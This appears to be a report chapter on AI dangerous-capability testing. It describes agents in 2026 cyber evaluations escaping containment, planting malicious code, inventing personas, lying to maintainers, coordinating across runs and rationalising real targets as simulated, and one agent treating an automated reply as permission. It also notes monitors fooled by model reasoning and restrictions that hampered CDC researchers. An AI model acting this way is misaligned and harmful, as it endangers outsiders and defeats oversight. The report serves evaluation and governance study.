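Evaluators usually guard against harm by running the agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* warns that safe testing gets harder as models become more capable. A sandbox with an open internet connection protects the evaluators' other computers but not anyone else's.

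### The UK AISI incident of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents that UK AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations. The institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one and ran seven models 122 times in total. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't have to break out of anything. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as it usually did.

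In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to reach its target through a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people would install. It submitted the code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent had mistaken two unconnected developers for part of the exercise because of coincidental matches in its searches. When another user called the code malicious, the agent denied it and posted a new malicious version, which it described as a fix for an accident.

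Agents in separate runs also began to cooperate. One left account details and instructions in public for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Some of the later agents may have misbehaved only because an earlier one had left this help, so the observed rate of 21% (9 of 43 runs) may not be a good estimate for an agent working without it.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff found the malicious code, stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert, but the agents had been active for up to three days. The alert came from general security monitoring because the evaluation had no monitoring of its own. If the agent hadn't used Tor, it might have continued for longer.

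People outside the institute stopped the attack. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was wary of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm but acknowledged that several cases came close to causing it, and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

### What caused it

AISI names several causes. The task was hard and the agents were persistent. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the exercise. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because that hadn't seemed necessary before.

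Fixing the faulty prompt might not have prevented this behaviour, since Mythos 5 behaved the same way in other runs when it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended. Clearer rules might not have been enough either. OpenAI said that both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions involved going online in ways its prompt prohibited, according to The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*. This is hard to reconcile with AISI's statement in its technical report, as reported by Out-Law, that it had not explicitly told agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet.

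On 23 October 2026 the institute published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a deeper investigation by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026). They rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation, gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work so far, and either let it continue or asked whether attacking would do harm. According to *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* in The Indian Express, they repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate didn't fall. Mythos 5 often agreed that an attack would harm real people and then attacked anyway.

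Mythos 5 gave bad reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated, but never bad reasons for thinking that they were real. A model that was simply confused would probably make mistakes in both directions. AISI calls this pattern motivated reasoning, because the errors always allowed the model to continue.

Anthropic also replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% is the likelihood of an attack once the agent had reached that point, not the likelihood that a new run would end in one. The comparison between models is more useful because all four started from the same point. However, Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies.

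AISI also said in August that it planned to have METR review the incident independently and that the two were still working out the scope. METR does not appear to have published such a review.

### Other tests that reached outsiders

UK AISI's incident came about two weeks after a larger one. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of an internal cyber evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked.

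Anthropic has disclosed four incidents, all in tests that the same outside partner built. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but someone had set up the network wrongly. OpenAI reported a similar mistake in a test by Irregular, described in Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*.

| Agents under test | How they got online | What they did to outsiders |
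|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, internal test | Broke out through a previously unknown flaw | Attacked Hugging Face |
| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, UK AISI | AISI allowed it | Tried to plant malicious code and deceive people |
| Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's partner | Network error | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then got into a security company's database |
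| Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's partner | Network error | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, copied user data and deleted records |
| Internal Anthropic model, Anthropic's partner | Network error | Broke into other organisations' accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's partner | Network error | Broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task |
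| GPT-5.6 Sol, Irregular | Network error | Broke into a real website |

The Indian Express reports that Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also disclosed unwanted behaviour by agents. Kumari reports that the case involving Meta's Muse Spark model exposed weaknesses in testing environments.

The incidents need different remedies. Correct network settings would have prevented Anthropic's four and the one at Irregular, while UK AISI would have had to decide against open access. Neither measure would have been enough to prevent the Hugging Face attack, because the agents broke through the isolation.

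Finding past incidents is also difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It discovered a fourth while collecting transcripts for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe. METR is investigating all four under an agreement that gives it access to transcripts and staff. It had much less to work with for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on the company's own report.

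### Studying the behaviour without real targets

Once evaluators know about an incident, they can recreate it with simulated people and websites. UK AISI did this with GPT-6 Astra before the model's release and published the results on 28 September 2026. The agent worked in a sandbox without internet access and with its cyber classifiers turned off. It started with a summary of earlier failed attempts, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*.

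GPT-5.5 never completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in this test, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 6.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 29.2% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities, deceived simulated developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

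Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking is an improvement, but it doesn't prevent harm if the model takes a vague answer as a yes. Companies that let agents work unsupervised could repeat this test's mistake if their systems answer permission requests automatically.

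These percentages don't predict what Astra would do on the real internet. Each run began after a series of failures, which is probably when an agent is most likely to break the rules. Astra may also have detected signs that the environment was simulated. It could then have attacked because it inferred that nobody would get hurt, or behaved well because it inferred that someone was watching, so the error could go in either direction.

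Anthropic ran into the same problem when it recreated one of its own incidents. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the test.

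Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model writes that its targets aren't real. This is sensible, because Mythos 5 had written the same about targets who were real people. But a replay can only test for behaviour that someone has already seen. AISI calls the search for new kinds of failure an urgent open question.

### Containing the next test

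UK AISI announced three changes in August. Its staff must now justify giving a test access to the internet, which is no longer allowed by default, and new network controls will restrict what an agent can reach. Live monitoring will flag or block actions outside the test's scope. Test designers will assume that an agent may exceed its instructions, limit in advance what it could do, and check that each task can be solved by the intended route.

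On 1 October AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Isolating a test from the internet may reduce its accuracy less than evaluators feared, at least for the strongest models. In December AISI reported results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, which it ran without internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but it might have got further if it could have downloaded tools.

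Configuration errors still happen. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router in Zero Energy let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The mistake made the test easier than AISI had intended, but it affected no one outside because the range was offline.

Anthropic has built a classifier that detects agents trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting online. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably detected the behaviour when tested on its past incidents. Another set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they classed the targets as simulated based on that reasoning.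 Evaluators would therefore be unwise to rely on monitors that accept a model's explanations without checking them.

Isolation may also become less dependable. In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke out of a web browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI now says that safeguards for such a model must be in place during development and must cover the model's own unauthorised actions as well as misuse by people. AISI (2026) says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. No evaluator can yet guarantee this for a model that is good at finding unknown flaws in the software that contains it.

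### Test conditions or early warning

The incidents may reflect the test conditions more than the models. Evaluators had told the agents to attack something, switched off the safeguards and in some runs made the task seem impossible. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and it found that the classifiers on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked its three main incidents. Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt by the developers. That is hard to believe of the July case, because a government institute that doesn't sell models discovered it and made it public.

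Anthropic also favoured this reading at first. In July it described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement, saying it shouldn't have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

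The July runs are also evidence that the conditions alone don't explain the unsanctioned actions. Open access gave all seven models the opportunity, but only two took such actions. The other five took none in 44 runs on the same two ranges. This wasn't a clean experiment, because the faulty prompts may not have affected every model equally and agents learned from what others had left behind.

The incidents therefore look like a real early warning, though of a dangerous tendency, which the cyber tests were not designed to measure. The warning applies most to companies that give agents long tasks, broad access and little supervision, as developers increasingly do in their own research. It applies much less to someone using a chatbot with its normal safeguards.

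An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find the transcripts of the break-ins until August. If Anthropic had found and disclosed them at the time, UK AISI would have had about six months to reconsider open internet access before the July tests.

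## Deciding whether the results amount to a warning

Once the tests have run and reviewers have corrected the scores, someone has to decide what the results mean together, and they often seem to contradict each other. In 2025, AI models outscored the average expert on virology questions and gave red teamers answers that worried them, yet novices with AI were no more likely than novices without it to finish Active Site's laboratory tasks. All of these results can be right, because they concern different steps in the risk model.

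### Which link each result concerns

The table divides a biological attack into four links.

| Link | Tests that bear on it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the science and planning the work | Question sets, written uplift trials, red teaming | AI helps a lot |
| Obtaining the materials | Red teaming, a few agent tasks | Thin: in 2025 one agent partly completed one such task |
| Making the weapon | Laboratory uplift trials, troubleshooting questions | No clear effect on finishing the work with models from mid-2025 |
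| Releasing it | Mostly red teaming | Some worrying answers, little systematic testing |

Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of making a workable plan and, with such a plan, a 2% chance of carrying it out. The chance of success is 0.4%. If AI raises the chance of a workable plan to 80% but doesn't help carry it out, the chance of success is 1.6%, four times as high. Help with planning can therefore raise the overall risk even if a laboratory trial finds no effect. But evaluators can easily count the same help twice. Active Site's participants had to work out their own methods, so the trial already measured part of what the question sets measure.

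Testers have mostly neglected the last step of an attack, the release of the weapon. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio said that the operational side of bioweapons was less well understood than the laboratory work. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people by releasing a homemade nerve agent on the Tokyo subway. The release was crude, and a better plan might have killed hundreds. A model that could have helped only with the release would look harmless in a laboratory trial.

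### How much a null result should change an estimate

Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that AI doubles the 6.6% success rate of Active Site's control group or has no effect. If AI has no effect, a trial with 77 people per group will report no significant difference about 95% of the time. If AI does double the rate, the trial will still report no significant difference about 72% of the time, because it is too small to detect a doubling reliably. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a doubling after such a result is

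(0.5 × 0.72) / (0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 43%

The null result has lowered the probability of a real doubling only from 50% to 43%. With 320 people per group, the trial would miss a real doubling 20% of the time, and a null result would lower the probability to about 17%.

An evaluator can learn more from the figures than from the words "not significant". Active Site's 95% interval for the ratio of success rates was 0.24 to 2.62. If the errors in the logarithm of that ratio follow a bell curve, the probability of a doubling falls to about 25%. With the post hoc estimate that combines all five tasks (1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62), the probability hardly changes, at 48%. The combined estimate uses more of the data, but it concerns a typical single task. With either estimate, a doubling remains too likely to ignore.

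The same method can combine different kinds of evidence. Suppose the evaluator thinks that red teamers are twice as likely to get usable answers from a model that doubles novices' success as from one that has no effect. If they get usable answers, the odds of a doubling rise from 1:1 to 2:1. The null result then lowers them to about 1.5:1 (2 × 0.72 / 0.95), a probability of about 60%. The factor of two is a guess, but writing it down lets colleagues challenge it. Multiplying in this way assumes that the results are independent. Two question sets on virology largely repeat each other, so an evaluator shouldn't count them as separate evidence.

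### Waiting for proof or acting on doubt

A company with a 43% or 60% probability still needs a rule for when to add precautions. A proof rule requires them once tests have shown that the model is dangerous, while a precautionary rule requires them once tests can no longer rule out the danger. If the agreed limit is a doubling, Active Site's result would trigger precautions under the precautionary rule, because its interval includes a doubling, but not under the proof rule, because the interval also includes the possibility of no effect.

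The rules also give companies different incentives. Under the proof rule, a company that runs small trials with weak elicitation is less likely to find anything that would restrict its model, whereas under the precautionary rule, a company that wants fewer restrictions has to run tests good enough to clear the model. The precautionary rule is therefore better suited to early warning, at least where the precautions are filters and monitoring rather than a ban.

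However, the precautionary rule can seriously hinder legitimate users. Digital Trends, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with the work of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control during a hantavirus outbreak. The rule also makes ratings less informative once models do so well on the tests that no new model can be cleared, because every new model then gets the same rating, whether or not it is more dangerous than the last.

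### Two precautionary ratings

Anthropic applied the precautionary rule to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It released the model under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025).

OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code. The company said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as High anyway.

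The test results were mixed. On 350 virology questions, the agent did no better than earlier OpenAI models, though all of them beat the average human score of 40%. It did better than earlier models at correcting faulty laboratory protocols, but still worse than the median expert. Specialists from the company Signature Science found that it did not significantly help with designing new threats. The agent answered four of ten hard SecureBio questions that required searching the literature, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. Two SecureBio virologists spent about ten hours with the agent and found that it could combine background knowledge, experimental design and practical help in one conversation.

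Another seven experts each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version. They thought the model could save graduate students and researchers from other fields days of work. But it got details wrong, and they judged that these errors could make someone with some experience lose months and thousands of dollars.

OpenAI based its decision on the trend. Its earlier models were already close to High, and it argued that several small steps could together take a model past the threshold. This reasoning makes a gradual rise harder to miss. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the rating as an example of the precaution that new technologies need. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating for the same reason.

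OpenAI gave its first High rating for cyber to GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating a whole attack, and working consistently. It tested each skill separately. Failing any test would have been a reason to rule out High, but passing all three was "necessary but not sufficient", because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the consistency test covered only web applications. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High.

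The new model differed little from its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on some of the tests. OpenAI said GPT-5.2-Codex had not been consistent enough for High, but it scored 87% on the consistency test, compared with 90% for the new model. The test had 34 tasks, each run three times, so the gap was about three runs out of 102, which could easily be chance. If OpenAI based its decision on that test, the older model might have warranted the same precautions.

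### Critical for Astra, CB-1 for Claude

OpenAI used both rules in turn for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, because of tests from the previous few days, it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached that threshold.

The evidence on Astra was much more direct than the evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. On that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Irregular, an outside testing company,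 got a similar result with real systems. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still had to judge whether success against a few products meant that Astra could attack "many" critical systems, as the threshold requires.

OpenAI rated Astra High but not Critical in biology. It based the High rating partly on four question sets. Because Astra often refused to answer, OpenAI also calculated a score that counts each refusal as correct.

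| What the questions test | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge (multiple choice) | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

On the hands-on questions, Astra passed the threshold only after the adjustment, which added 16 correct answers out of 60. The adjustment doesn't necessarily exaggerate Astra's ability, since it got 38 of the other 44 questions right, a rate that would give it 86% overall. OpenAI said that two of the sets might have become too easy to be informative, and that laboratory uplift studies "may ultimately change" its conclusion.

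For the Critical level, OpenAI tested whether Astra could predict the results of biological experiments. Astra missed all four thresholds, coming closest on a test about packaging viruses for gene therapy, where it scored 0.53 and needed 0.60. But OpenAI called three of the thresholds difficult to set and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, so it is less clear what the scores mean.

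Anthropic has reached similar conclusions about Claude. It treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having CB-1 abilities, which concern known weapons, but not CB-2 abilities, which concern new ones. It also treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 and gave it the same protections. Anthropic said in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that ruling out CB-2 was a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which might have been enough to treat the model as CB-2 under a strict precautionary rule.

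Anthropic now relies less on such rules. Its 2026 policy puts less weight on ruling a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card. An overall assessment can include evidence that no single test captures, but it makes the decision harder for outsiders to check. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model but thought its process for making such decisions was "breaking down".

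### Whether the warnings came early

For two of the three OpenAI ratings, the public learned of the danger on the day the model came out.

| Model and danger | Earlier sign | Rating | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, biology | June 2025: OpenAI described its preparations as models approached High | 17 July 2025 | Same day |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cyber | November 2025: OpenAI expected models to reach High soon | 5 February 2026 | Same day |
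| GPT-6 Astra, cyber | 7 August 2026: OpenAI could not rule out Critical | 1 September 2026 | From 3 September 2026 |

The forecasts were more useful than the ratings. OpenAI predicted in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max system card that models would cross the High cyber threshold "in the near future", and it treated a model as High about three months later. With Astra, the first public doubt came 27 days before release. That was enough time to strengthen the company's existing safeguards, but probably not to build new ones.

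The first misuse is harder to date because attackers hide it and companies rarely disclose it. Digital Trends reported that in the summer of 2025, after an upgrade to ChatGPT, hundreds of people began asking it about poisons and bioweapons. Experts later judged some of the answers dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned accounts involved. No attack is known to have resulted. The High rating therefore came at about the right time, but the safeguards it triggered didn't stop all the dangerous answers.

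OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, five months after the company's first High rating for cyber capability. OpenAI thinks the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack, but its framework required strong safeguards during development only for a Critical rating. The High rating had given timely warning of the capability, but the precautions it triggered didn't cover development, when the harm occurred.

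A warning about one company's model can also apply to models that company doesn't control. In May, ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had passed 71.4% of UK AISI's expert cyber tasks, compared with 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected partners the month before. That restriction may have kept Mythos Preview away from attackers, but within weeks a similar ability was available in GPT-5.5, although with OpenAI's safeguards.

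Open-weight models set a later and firmer deadline for defenders, because nobody can withdraw them once people have downloaded them. If the lag of four to seven months that AISI found on cyber tasks holds, open-weight models would have caught up with GPT-5.3-Codex between June and September 2026 and would match Astra between January and April 2027. Defenders would then have about five to eight months from OpenAI's announcement on 7 August to find and fix the flaws that such a model could exploit.

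This estimate is rough. Matching Astra may take longer because it was an unusually large step, or less time because the lag has been shrinking. The estimate applies only to cyber tasks, so it can't be used to predict how quickly open-weight models will catch up in biology.

### What companies did

Most of the ratings led to restrictions on who could use a model's most dangerous abilities. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI introduced automated monitoring and a "trusted access" scheme for advanced cyber work, according to Fortune (2026). For Astra, it initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI also warned ordinary users that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to cyber security.

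OpenAI also slowed development. On 7 August it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and better protection for the model's weights. It had separately paused some training for two weeks and held back a large training run until 28 August. The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI was responding to harm that had already happened rather than to a test result.

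Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in September OpenAI dropped plans for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the clearest case of a company acting on a warning before release, and the warning was about the model's tendencies rather than its capabilities.

### Who gets to decide

The companies choose the tests, set the thresholds and judge whether a model has crossed them, and they also stand to gain from its release. Stelling and colleagues found few internal checks on this conflict of interest. Seven of the 12 companies they reviewed scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero. Many policies said only that a company "may consider" steps such as pausing development.

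The companies have repeatedly given their own models worrying ratings and accepted delays and restrictions as a result, so the ratings aren't meaningless. But this doesn't show that they are reliable, because a Critical rating is also publicity for a model's capabilities, and we rarely learn when a company has decided against a warning after seeing borderline results. Outside testing only partly helps, since Irregular evaluated Astra in cooperation with OpenAI.

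Laws now give some of these policies legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety policy, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Policies with wording such as "may consider" are hard to violate. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give their policies to regulators.

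UK AISI is more independent, but it can't block a release, and developers cooperate with it voluntarily. A company that dislikes its findings could release the model anyway and refuse access to the next one. Supporters can reply that companies may share more with a partner than with a regulator, and that the institute has influenced them without formal powers. For example, it found a universal bypass for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then changed its safeguards. But voluntary cooperation works best when the remedy is a better filter. If the right response to a warning were to cancel a profitable release, it would be a weak guarantee that the company would do so.

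## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

The public can only judge whether a company acted sensibly on a test result if someone publishes the result and explains how the testers got it. But an attacker who read a complete account of a dangerous-capability test could learn whatever the testers learned from the model. Evaluators therefore have to decide which details to release, to whom and when.

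In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute said it would keep the details of its methods confidential, because people who knew them could manipulate the tests. It would publish only some of its results and hold back information that was proprietary, sensitive or related to national security. Ilott and Leung repeated nine months later that the institute couldn't release everything. This policy is a reasonable starting point, but almost anything can be called sensitive. A decision to withhold something is easier to challenge if the evaluator says what harm publishing it would do.

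### Four reasons for secrecy

| Reason | Details it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker could use the information | Dangerous answers, working bypasses, unknown flaws in real software | Until someone fixes the bypass or flaw; indefinitely for weapon instructions |
| Publication would spoil the test | Questions, answers, scoring rubrics, the layout of a simulated network | Until the evaluators retire the test |
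| The information is a developer's secret | Unannounced models and release dates, training methods, the design of safeguards | Until release for a release date; often much longer for training methods |
| National security is involved | Intelligence about people who want weapons, classified knowledge of how weapons work | Until the government declassifies it, which may take decades |

Once a model is public, its score on a test rarely falls under any of these. Knowing that an agent succeeded in 37% of runs doesn't help anyone break into a hospital. A high score could, however, draw attackers to a particular model, and McCaslin and colleagues list such "attention hazards" alongside dangerous information.

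Evaluators may also have more than one reason to withhold a detail. Publishing a retired biology question no longer spoils a test, but the answer may still help someone make a weapon. Evaluators could record their reasons for each omission and a date to review it, so that they don't keep something secret only because nobody has looked at it again.

### How UK AISI handles information

UK AISI's code names for companies and testing exercises mainly protect developers' secrets. Someone outside the testing team who sees a message about an exercise shouldn't be able to tell that a particular company is about to release a model. Restricting material to named groups of staff reduces the number of people who could leak a company's plans or a dangerous answer. AISI also regularly has people try to break into its systems to find weaknesses.

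The institute asks developers not to log its tests, which protects the questions but can make harm harder to discover afterwards. Anthropic found its four incidents by searching saved transcripts. If a developer agrees not to keep records, the evaluator has to keep complete ones and search them itself.

In 2024 the institute was still working out how to tell a developer about a finding that might involve national security. The engineers who could fix the problem might not have security clearance. Officials could tell them which questions to block without explaining why, but the list would reveal which techniques worried the government.

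### Four levels of disclosure

Suppose the agent in the hospital example fetched the file in 74 of 200 runs (37%, with a 95% interval of 31% to 44%) after all the checks. The evaluators had agreed beforehand that anything above 30% would be worrying. An expert took five hours to find a bypass that got the same help from the public version. In a few runs, the agent used a previously unknown flaw in software that real hospitals rely on.

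| Who | What they would be told | What the evaluators would hold back |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The score, the model version and settings, and the full bypass | The network's layout and any secret information about the gang |
| The government | The score, how it compares with other models, and which kinds of hospital are exposed | The developer's training methods |
| Trusted evaluators | The test, its scoring and the transcripts, so that they can repeat it | The release date, and the bypass until the developer has fixed it |
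| The public | The model's name, the score and its interval, the 30% limit, that safeguards were off and nobody defended the network, and that a bypass took five hours | The network's layout, the bypass and the software flaw |

The company that makes the hospital software also has to know about the flaw, and it should hear before the public does because it has to write the fix. Hospitals then need time to install it.

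The developer should get the result the same day, and the government soon afterwards. Deciding when to tell the public is harder. If the model won't come out for two months, publishing its name would reveal the company's plans, but waiting for the release would give hospitals two months less to prepare. The evaluators could publish the score immediately and add the name later. Only a few companies build such models, so readers might guess which one it was, but that would do less harm than leaving hospitals without a warning.

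### What evaluators have published

In May 2024, UK AISI published results for models from several major companies without naming the models. Readers could learn roughly what the technology could do, but they couldn't tell which company needed to improve its safeguards, and other researchers couldn't repeat the tests on the same models. Later that year, the British and American institutes published joint reports that named Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Naming models makes results much more useful, but it also gives a company more reason to refuse access if it expects a bad result.

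System cards contain far more detail about a single model, but the developer writes them. For example, much of what we know about the British and American institutes' tests of GPT-5.5 comes from OpenAI's summary. Anthropic also publishes risk reports and can redact sensitive passages from them. An outsider who reads only the report, as METR did in 2026, can find weak arguments but can't tell whether evidence has been left out.

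Before publishing an account of its own incident in July 2026, UK AISI told GitHub, the code-sharing platform where agents had tried to plant malicious code. The two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties. If it had published first, attackers could have looked for the malicious code while it was still online.

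The public report named both models, gave the number of runs and listed the institute's own mistakes. A separate technical report gave further detail. The institute could have protected its relationships with Anthropic and OpenAI by leaving the models unnamed, but companies using Mythos 5 would then not have known that the warning concerned them.

### The STREAM reporting standard

Readers who can't see the questions can still judge a test if its authors describe it well enough. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the STREAM standard for this purpose in August 2025, with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. It is a checklist of 28 items for question sets about chemistry and biology. No test needs all 28, because some are alternatives.

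| Group | What a company should report | What readers can judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 items) | The ability tested and the risk model; which scores would show that the ability is present or absent; a sample question and answer | Whether the test concerns the danger in question |
| Construction and scoring (9) | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring; who wrote and checked the answers. For human graders: who they were, how they graded and how closely they agreed. For an AI grader: which model, what instructions it had and whether anyone checked its grades | Whether the score is reliable |
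| Elicitation (3) | The exact model version; which safeguards were on; what the testers did to bring out its full ability | Whether the score may be too low |
| Performance (3) | Average or best scores; the margin of error and number of runs; results under other conditions | Whether a difference could be chance |
| Baseline (5) | If people took the test: who they were, how they scored, and what time and tools they had. If not: why not, and another comparison | Whether the score is high or low |
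| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion and the evidence for it; what would have changed it; a forecast; how long staff had to consider the results before release; any serious disagreement | Whether the conclusion follows |

Suppose a company says only that its model scored 55% on a secret biology test. Readers can't tell whether this is good or bad. They can interpret the score better if the company adds that biology students score 60%, that it had agreed beforehand to treat anything below 60% as reassuring, and that the model refused 20% of the questions, which were counted as wrong. The first two facts suggest that the model lacks the ability, but the third means it could have scored as high as 75% if it had answered every question. Readers can work this out without seeing any of the questions.

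For most items, a report earns half a point for meeting a stated minimum and a full point for giving more detail. A company can black out the pathogen and the laboratory steps in its sample question, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. If a detail isn't safe to publish, the company can give it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's confirmation.

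*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria compared across the reports, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and seven were met by none. Descriptions of individual tests met a smaller share of the criteria. The best in the Gemini report at least partly met only 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the best in the o3 report met 11 of 20. No report included a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a description of what result would have changed its conclusion.

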